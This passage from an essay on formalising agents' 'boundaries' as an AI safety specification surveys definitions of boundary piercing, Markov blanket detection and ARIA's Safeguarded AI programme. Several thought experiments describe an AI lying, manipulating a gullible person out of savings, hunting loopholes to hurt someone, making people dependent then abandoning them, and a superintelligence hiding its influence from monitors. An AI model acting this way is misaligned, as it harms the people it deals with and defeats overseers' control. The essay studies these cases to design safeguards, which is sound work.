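The example of sealing someone in with concrete shows how the comparison with $a_0$ works. Suppose $M$ gives people a 99% chance of getting out of their front door when they try. Someone sealed inside fails every time, and each failure has a 1% chance under $M$, or about 6.6 bits of surprise. $M^+$ can include the effect of the concrete and so predict the failures, which means the action pierces the boundary. But if the person was already a prisoner, each failed attempt carried 6.6 bits of surprise under $M$ before anyone poured the concrete. The extra wall adds no more, and davidad accepts that it would not count as piercing.

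Raw infiltration has no such baseline, because it counts influence regardless of who caused it. Davidad's definition measures how much influence one particular action adds, which is more useful for judging an AI's plan. However, it gives less protection to people whose boundaries somebody else has already broken.

The definition also depends on normal operating conditions. Ordinary speech doesn't pierce a boundary, but a sound loud enough to damage the ear does, even though both arrive by the same route. Raw infiltration misses some of these differences. If one measures error in bits of surprise, and only for the person's next viscera and actions, $\Delta(a)$ is infiltration plus the gap between $M$ and the best rule that ignores the environment. The gap grows when somebody stops deciding as $M$ predicts, as in the earlier example of reversed beliefs, where infiltration is 0 but $\Delta$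 is about 2.5 bits. $M$ must stay fixed for this to work, because refitting it to the person after the change would remove the gap. Davidad doesn't discuss refitting, but in his answers he repeatedly refers to what is typical for humans, which suggests a fixed model.

Someone therefore has to decide what the model treats as typical. Education, friendship and grief change people's minds, and a model that left these out would classify a good teacher as an intruder. But if the model included everything people now do to one another, it would classify a lot of cruelty as normal.

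Other answers in the same thread don't treat piercing as objective. On this view, who is best placed to prevent a distraction matters more than whether the distracting remark pierces a membrane. Usually that is the listener, who should become less distractible, because people who could declare their own boundaries at will could use them to extort things from others. But if somebody blows an airhorn in your ear, society has agreed to blame that person. This is a sensible description of manners, but an AI that had to follow it would need to know a society's conventions, whereas Critch hoped that observers could find boundaries by counting bits.

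### Manipulation is the weak point

Davidad's answer about the advertisement is the least certain of the seven, and he calls this a weak point of the boundaries concept. He thinks an unprecedented "superstimulus", a message far more compelling than anything people normally encounter, would pierce the boundary, but familiar advertising techniques would not, even though he considers them "already pretty bad".

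Suppose $M$ also covers how perceptions depend on events, and assigns a 10% probability to each thing a person hears being false. An AI that always lies then causes about 3.3 bits of surprise at each step, so it pierces the boundary. This improves on the infiltration formula, which gives 0 for any lie. But an AI that lies 10% of the time matches the model exactly and scores 0, even if it picks the most damaging lies. To detect that, the model would need to include what the lies are about and how they affect people.

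The definition has a related gap for bad trades. An AI could wait until other people's advertising had made somebody gullible, then take that person's savings through a series of voluntary deals. Davidad says this definitely does not pierce the boundary, because the AI did not create the gullibility. The definition therefore gives the least support to Lakin's example of the mind that must hold off manipulation.

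Davidad suggested two additional rules. The first would forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with humans at all. Confined supervisory AIs of about human ability would enforce this by rejecting any proposed action that they could interpret as a message with real content. The second would use the writer Mariven's criterion for deception, but this requires modelling human mental states as beliefs about the world, which davidad says is not completely accurate. He wanted to see more work and more approaches.

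A commenter replied that a ban on communication was probably "not on the table" because companies and countries already used such systems to influence people, and advertisers had a direct incentive to continue. A ban would also rule out the assistants that Lakin wanted for defence, at least if they were superhuman and acted on their own.

### Viruses and nutrients

Lakin himself raised a puzzle about cells. Viruses generally don't break through a cell's membrane. The cell lets them in, as it lets in nutrients. If infection is a boundary violation and feeding is not, the theory has to explain the difference without referring to what the cell prefers.

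Nobody in the thread solved this, but davidad's definition suggests a partial answer. A cell that absorbs sugar keeps behaving as a model of a typical cell predicts, while an infected cell starts making viruses, which the model doesn't predict. So we can tell the two apart without referring to preferences. But prediction error alone doesn't distinguish an infection from a cure. Gene therapy can use a modified virus to deliver a working copy of a faulty gene, and the cured cell also stops behaving as the old model predicts.

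Lakin (2024), in *Boundary violations vs boundary dissolution*, draws a possibly useful distinction between violating a boundary and dissolving it. A boundary as a whole can survive some violations, but dissolving it destroys the agent's capacity to be sovereign. For example, a cell's boundary survives a successful gene therapy but not a virus that bursts the cell. However, a standard that prohibited only dissolution would permit the many serious injuries that fall short of it.

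### Hurting Steve without touching him

Another commenter described a way to hurt a man called Steve while leaving his membrane intact. Someone who knew Steve before the protective AI existed creates minds that Steve would care about, hurts them, and never tells him. Nothing enters or leaves Steve, and predictions about him stay just as accurate.

One possible reply is that those minds would have membranes too. If the AI protects every being that can suffer, torturing them is already forbidden. The same reply covers a simpler case from the thread, in which somebody harms a person by killing their family. But it doesn't cover starving the created minds or leaving them in misery, because under davidad's definition, destroying food and withholding help don't pierce a membrane.

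The commenter's main argument does not depend on this hole. *A necessary membrane formalism feature*, for which Lakin provided funding, develops the argument for an AI that acts autonomously, takes its goals from billions of people, applies the same rules to all of them, and can think of strategies that humans cannot. Suppose this AI wants to hurt Steve but also wants to leave his membrane intact. Even if the designers patch every hole that humans can find, the AI can look for others. Reliable protection must therefore prevent the AI from wanting to hurt Steve. The membrane can do this only if it also covers the decision about which preferences concerning Steve the AI will adopt.

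This extension doesn't give Steve control over everything he cares about. If he and a stranger both care how an AI treats a historical monument, they can't both have the final say, so membranes that covered outcomes would contradict each other. Another example in the post is two fanatics who each demand that any AI punish the other as a heretic, so no AI is acceptable to both. Such a conflict would defeat davidad's plan to consider only actions that leave everyone better off than having no AI, and Critch's hope for a fallback in bargaining that everyone could accept.

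The argument is strong when the AI already has a hostile goal. It applies less directly to davidad's boxed planner, which would have no reason to search for ways to hurt Steve unless people wrote one into its objective. But people could do that, so davidad's plan would still need a rule about what the objective may contain.

### People who depend on the AI

Lakin has a harder time with the automated economy that stops serving people who can no longer run it, because that case doesn't depend on hidden victims and could kill everyone. His reply about theft relies on the idea that when Alice makes a promise to Bob, she gives him something of herself and he plans around it, so breaking the promise takes something that is now his. This account doesn't cover an AI that made itself indispensable without promising anything.

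Davidad's definition doesn't close the gap, whichever baseline one chooses. Stopping maintenance looks like an omission if judged alone, and like something the AI did if judged together with building the dependence. Either way, people die because their food runs out, and davidad had already answered that destroying somebody's food almost surely doesn't pierce their boundary. He relies here on the separate list of things an AI must provide.

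That list has to be complete enough to prevent extinction. Another commenter pointed out that blocking out the sun would wipe out humanity without affecting anyone's boundary. A requirement to keep the climate habitable would rule this out, and davidad expects a "handful" of such goals to be enough. Each addition makes the specification longer and more dependent on what humans need, although a list of what people need to survive is still much shorter than a list of everything they value.

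### Too narrow or too wide

One commenter doubted that any precise definition could work. If the membrane is narrow, it will be easy to think of ways to torture or destroy the agent without piercing it. Widening the membrane to include everything that could affect the agent would prevent this, but then people's membranes would overlap and everyone would constantly have to pierce everyone else's. The theory would need to specify which crossings people have implicitly agreed to, and the membrane itself would add nothing.

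If your membrane stops at your skin, someone who burns the crops you eat doesn't pierce it. Someone in the thread suggested extending membranes to property, but the questioner replied that the food belongs to a farmer. To protect you, your membrane would have to include the farmer's field, and the farmer has a better claim to it than you do.

Another participant objected that the commenter had asserted the dilemma for all membranes without proving it. The thread also contains a more exact conjecture, that any property of the membrane stated without reference to what is inside will very probably either let an adversary damage the inside or be so restrictive that enforcing it does damage. "Damage" here means moving the agent towards a state that its own preferences rank lower. This conjecture is also unproven, allows for exceptions, and measures damage by preferences, which Lakin wanted to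 do without.

The dilemma shows that an intact membrane does not guarantee safety, though Lakin did not fully claim that it does. Davidad deliberately chose a narrow definition and fills the gaps with other requirements. Whether the membrane is still useful depends on how much those requirements have to cover, which is little for violence but most of the problem for manipulation.

Overlap causes trouble even with narrow membranes, because groups can have them too. A participant in the thread argued that friendships, families, companies and cities all act to some extent as single beings and defend themselves. Someone else asked about a fully remote company, whose only clear membranes seem to be the bodies of its staff. The first participant wanted a formula that would add up all possible membranes and naturally give most weight to individual humans. When someone asked why humans shouldn't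 simply be written into the specification, the participant accepted this as a backstop, but asked what would happen to dogs and to people outside the group that the specification protects.

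## 2023–2026: Attempts to find and measure real boundaries

Critch's formulas and davidad's definition of piercing both assume a world already divided into a person and their surroundings. A physical model does not include this division. Before an AI can check whether a plan would pierce someone's boundary, somebody has to find that boundary in the AI's model and track it as the person moves.

### The hopping grasshopper

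In November 2023 Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, published an argument by Sam Eisenstat that Markov blankets cannot serve as boundaries. Lakin illustrated it with a grasshopper in *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*. The example uses a causal model in which each variable, or node, describes the contents of one small region of space at one moment. A Markov blanket is a set of these nodes. The grasshopper will hop left or right depending on what it senses, and the model gives each direction a 50% chance.

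No fixed set of nodes contains all of the grasshopper and nothing else. A blanket drawn around both landing places also encloses empty air. Leaving out both places loses the grasshopper when it hops, and including only the left one is wrong half the time.

A Markov blanket depends on a model's probabilities before anyone learns the values of the variables, so watching which way a grasshopper hops doesn't help to find its blanket. Once every value is known, no variable can give new information about another, so any set of nodes counts as a blanket. This is a problem for nearly everything people call an agent, because agents change course in response to what they meet. It isn't a problem for a rock or for a train that always keeps to its timetable. A model could instead have a single node for "the grasshopper at noon", wherever it is, but building that model requires finding the grasshopper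 first, so the blanket is no longer needed to locate it.

John Wentworth, another researcher in the field, replied that this notion of a blanket was too narrow. A blanket can be any quantity that depends on the state of the world, provided that the inside and the outside are independent once you know it. In symbols that are not Wentworth's, let $X_t$ be the grasshopper's location at time $t$ and $T_t(x)$ the surface temperature at location $x$. Then

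$$B_t = T_t(X_t)$$

is the temperature of the grasshopper's skin, wherever the grasshopper happens to be. No single node holds this quantity, but it is well defined, and you can learn that it is 30°C without learning where the grasshopper is. A full blanket would combine many such quantities, such as the light and pressure at the skin.

Wentworth conceded that the simplest version of the blanket idea still lacks a way to locate the agent. Demski retracted the argument, saying it had needlessly assumed that a blanket must relate neatly to a causal model. Lakin then removed the argument from his main post and also noted that three other alignment researchers had strongly disagreed with it. Another commenter thought it had never applied to Critch's concept of a boundary, which is already a function of the state of the world.

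The retraction leaves open how to recover cause and effect. Critch wants a boundary to have inputs and outputs, and Demski found it hard to see how variables unrelated to a causal model could provide them. Somebody could raise the grasshopper's skin temperature, $B_t$, to 30°C by warming the air around it or by chasing it onto a sunny rock, but a lizard may eat the grasshopper on the rock. "Set the skin temperature to 30°C" therefore doesn't describe one intervention with one set of effects.

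A commenter suggested building a simpler causal model on top of the physical one, with a map between their states. Interventions in the physical model would have to match interventions in the simpler one. Skin temperature alone would fail this requirement, but skin temperature and location together might meet it. Nobody in the discussion built such a model.

This gap matters more for davidad's definition of piercing than for Critch's infiltration formula. Critch's formula uses only probabilities, so one can calculate infiltration for a variable like $B_t$. Davidad's definition compares an action with its alternative, so it requires a model of what interventions do.

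### Two workshops in 2024

Lakin (2023) planned a workshop with "chefs", who had thought about boundaries for a long time and would choose research directions, and "cooks", who had time to carry out the projects. He sought about $40,000 so that four cooks could each start a month's work without waiting for funders, and the blogger Scott Alexander's grants programme gave him the money. Thirteen people attended this Conceptual Boundaries Workshop on 10–12 February 2024, including Lakin, davidad, Critch, Garrabrant, Demski, Miyazono and Jeff Beck of Duke University.

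The Mathematical Boundaries Workshop followed in Berkeley in April. Davidad had asked Lakin to plan it but could not attend. It was meant to settle mathematical choices and produce a more concrete model, after the February meeting had explored what people might want to do with boundaries. Many of the participants worked on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures relate and combine. On the second day, Nathaniel Virgo gave a talk on the good regulator theorem, which holds, roughly, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. The talk interested participants so much that they turned the rest of the workshop towards related ideas.

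Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024) describes how a small group went through the talk slowly. They listed its key words and symbols and found that each of them had been translating these into different mathematics. They had come to discuss what "boundary violation" means, but kept having to negotiate what "system" and "dynamics" mean. The post recommends that organisers of later workshops settle the meanings of such words in advance, and it proposes definitions based on the mathematician David Jaz Myers's theory of systems.

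In this scheme every system has an interface, which is the type of connection it offers to other systems. An interaction $\phi$ wires several interfaces $s_1,\dots,s_n$ together into a new one, $t$. If $S_1,\dots,S_n$ are systems with the matching interfaces, then wiring them together gives a composite system with interface $t$:

$$\mathsf{Sys}(\phi)(S_1,\dots,S_n)\in\mathsf{Sys}(t).$$

A household, for example, could be the composite of the people who live in it, with the front door and the telephone as its interface. A composite can itself be part of a larger system, which fits the earlier observation that families and companies have membranes too. But the scheme doesn't yet define a boundary violation. The post also lists other ideas that still need definitions, including state space, time and "part of the system", all of which Critch's definition uses.

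Other participants wrote about nondeterminism and about generalising the law of requisite variety (a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces). The discussion closest to the grasshopper was about gliders, patterns that travel across the grid of a simple computer simulation while the cells stay where they are.

Miyazono, who moderated in April, left with a distinction relevant to his earlier question about toxins. Some boundaries separate a body from its surroundings, while others are limits on the conditions in which an agent does well, such as a range of body temperatures. He suggested calling the first kind membranes and the second margins or "viability regimes". On this view, a dose of a toxin does harm when it pushes the body outside its margin, but someone would still have to decide where the margin lies.

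Miyazono also wanted a way to specify a violation in one scientific model and identify the same violation in another. For example, a chemist's model of a patient and a doctor's model should give the same result on whether a drug violates the patient's boundary. He warned that work on this problem could lead away from Critch's division into viscera, active boundary, passive boundary and environment.

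Lakin spent most of the grant on the April workshop and divided the remaining $10,100 among three people. Tushant Jha received $4,100 for a project that Lakin did not name, Manuel Baltieri received $3,000 to travel from Japan to a conference, and Thomas Cederborg received $3,000 to work on definitions of autonomy and boundaries.

### ARIA's specifications use harm

Davidad's programme at ARIA could have put boundaries into a working specification. But Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out its plan without mentioning agents' boundaries. His sample specification limits the chance that the AI harms anybody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing:

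$$P\big(\exists v:\ \text{Harmed}(v)\text{ with the AI acting, and not Harmed}(v)\text{ with the AI idle}\big)<10^{-4}.$$

The limit covers the chance that anyone is harmed, so it becomes stricter for each person as the population grows. If a system serves a million people whose risks are equal and independent, each person's risk has to stay below about one in ten billion.

The comparison with an idle AI resembles the baseline $a_0$ in davidad's definition of piercing, and it likewise fails to count harm to people who would have been harmed anyway. The builders of each model must define "Harmed" themselves. They could define it as a boundary violation, but the thesis doesn't propose this. Its suggested applications include electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials, where engineers can list particular harms such as blackouts without a general theory of what separates a person from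 the world.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a wider family of plans with the same three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. They too introduce specifications with the example that an AI must not take actions that may plausibly harm a human. They cite formal definitions of harm and causation, but admit that neither is easy to formalise in general. They also suggest using several specifications, or a probability distribution over them, since any single one may be inadequate.

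The ARIA programme has since moved further from davidad's original use for boundaries. In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems and expand its mathematical toolkit instead, because general AI systems were improving so quickly. By April 2026, davidad had handed the programme to Nora Ammann after almost three years in charge (ARIA, 2026).

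Ammann published a second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It gives the same kind of example as the first, an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing, and again doesn't mention agents' boundaries. Ammann now thinks countries are less likely to agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme will finish at the end of 2027. Neither version of the thesis updates the account of boundaries that davidad gave in his February 2024 dialogue with Lakin.

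Boundaries are comparatively easy to specify in cybersecurity. One of Ammann's examples is seL4, the verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by testers when it ran on real machines, including a manned helicopter. Such a core keeps programs from interfering with one another except through approved channels, which is close to what Critch wanted for people. But engineers can write down the boundaries between programs because they design them, and no comparable specification exists for people.

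### Labels that move with the object

Jeff Beck, who had attended the February workshop, worked with Maxwell Ramstead on finding boundaries in data without being told where they are. In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), they explain that a system contains far too many Markov blankets for each to mark an object. A common remedy is to require that a blanket always consist of the same elements. This rule excludes a flame moving along a fuse, because the flame burns different fuel from one moment to the next, but it still counts any arbitrary stretch of the fuse as an object.

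They let the labels change instead. At each moment, every observed element $i$ has a label $\omega_i(t)$ that places it in the environment, the boundary or the inside of an object. A patch of air could thus be labelled "inside" while the grasshopper occupies it and "environment" afterwards. The label cannot change directly from "inside" to "environment", because an element must pass through the boundary on its way out.

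A small set of summary variables describes each region, with $s$ for the environment, $b$ for the boundary and $z$ for the inside. In the simplest version they change according to a linear rule:

$$\begin{pmatrix}s'\\ b'\\ z'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}A_{ss}&A_{sb}&0\\ A_{bs}&A_{bb}&A_{bz}\\ 0&A_{zb}&A_{zz}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}s\\ b\\ z\end{pmatrix}+\text{constant}+\text{noise}.$$

The two zeros enforce the blanket by preventing the environment and the inside from affecting each other in a single step. Each element's measurements depend only on the summary variables for its current label. The algorithm alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the summary variables, then updates the rule and repeats. It chooses among the many possible blankets by favouring descriptions that need few variables. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each problem and kept the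 best-scoring solution.

They tested it on four simulated systems:

| System | What the algorithm found |
|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls | Most often, the moving balls were the object and the still ones the environment, with a boundary that appeared only briefly during collisions. |
| A burning fuse | The flame was the object, and the front and back of the burning zone were its boundary. The object disappeared when the flame went out. |
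| The Lorenz attractor, a point moving chaotically between two loops | The point was "object" near one loop, "environment" near the other and "boundary" in between. |
| Particles that form a cell-like structure | Five objects, including a simple membrane, a complex membrane and a tight nucleus. |

The fuse is a simple case of the grasshopper problem that the algorithm can solve, because the algorithm follows the boundary as it moves through a stationary medium. When an older method with fixed labels was applied to the Newton's cradle, it found one object centred on the middle ball, however the balls moved.

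The other results are less encouraging for a safety standard. In the second most common solution for the cradle, the still balls were the boundary, and the moving ball was labelled object on one side and environment on the other. Some runs on the fuse labelled the burned part as the object, though these scored worse. In the cell simulation, the membrane received a new object label when it grew whip-like arms. To protect a person for life, a standard has to identify them as the same person through much larger changes. Critch had hoped that different observers would agree on boundaries, but here a single program gives different answers on different runs, and a preference for simplicity is needed to choose between them. Beck and Ramstead say the labels have no metaphysical significance and are useful only for prediction and compression.

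They also define an object's type by the statistics of its boundary over time, so two objects whose boundaries behave identically are of the same type, whatever is inside them. This makes sense in engineering, where any pump with the right flow will do. It would be alarming as a standard for treating people, because replacing a person's inside with a mechanism that produced the same behaviour would not change the person's type. Critch's definition includes the inside, which he calls the viscera, in what has to survive.

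Beck and Ramstead warn that the current version of the method divides systems sensibly but doesn't predict reliably. Its linear rule treats every nonlinear effect as noise, and without fresh data the labels soon spread out until they no longer show which element belongs where. This seriously limits the method's use with davidad's definition of piercing, which depends on accurate prediction.

### Unsupervised agent discovery

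In December 2025 another algorithm, called unsupervised agent discovery, approached the problem more directly. It takes a table of numbers recorded over time, with no labels to say which belong to an agent, and works in five steps:

1. Discard the variables that hardly change.
2. Group the rest into $N$ clusters, putting variables that share a lot of information together.
3. Test whether each cluster has a Markov blanket, allowing a small leak of up to $\varepsilon$ bits.
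4. If the test fails, reduce $N$, which makes the clusters larger, and try again.
5. Sort each cluster's variables into inputs, outputs and internal states, and treat everything else as its environment.

In Critch's notation, the test in the third step is

$$I(V_{t+1};E_{t+1}\mid V_t,A_t,P_t)\le\varepsilon.$$

This resembles infiltration, but it compares the next state of the inside with the next state of the environment, whereas Critch uses the present environment. It can therefore miss a violation. In the earlier toy system, a device copies the present coin toss into a person's next memory, so infiltration is 1 bit. The next toss is independent of that memory, so this test measures 0 bits and accepts the blanket. The test would detect more violations in a world that changes slowly, where the next environment resembles the present one.

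The algorithm's developer tested it on simulated agents, simple controllers in a shared environment, and reported three failures. The algorithm soon merges agents that interact or share resources, because their separate clusters fail its test. It also counts agents that behave identically as one, such as solar panels in different places that respond to the sun in the same way. Finally, it tends to misclassify variables that rarely change, so the developer altered the simulated agents to make such changes more frequent. A real person's rare reactions, such as an immune response or a refusal to obey an order, may matter most for safety.

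Merging is the most serious of these failures for Lakin's proposal. An AI that manipulates somebody interacts with them heavily, so the algorithm may put both inside one boundary, and the manipulation would look like a process inside a single agent. Raising $\varepsilon$ would keep them separate, but it would also allow more leakage. A safer procedure would find the person's boundary before the AI starts interacting with them and hold it fixed, much as davidad's definition needs a fixed model of a typical person.

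The merging could also serve as a warning. A commenter on Demski's 2023 post had suggested mapping which agents influence which people, reasoning that a hostile superintelligence would act mainly through people it had persuaded. Its segment of the map would grow quickly, and investigators might trace it back to the computer at its source. The commenter acknowledged that the superintelligence might hide this growth.

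No version of unsupervised agent discovery yet finds agents in real-world data. The method needs many observations, and the number of combinations to check grows very quickly with the number of variables. A hidden common cause can also make it draw a boundary in the wrong place. Its developer notes that intervening would reveal more than watching, as when people prod something to see whether it evades them. But an observer can't record most of what happens inside a human, and prodding people hard enough to find their boundaries could violate those boundaries.
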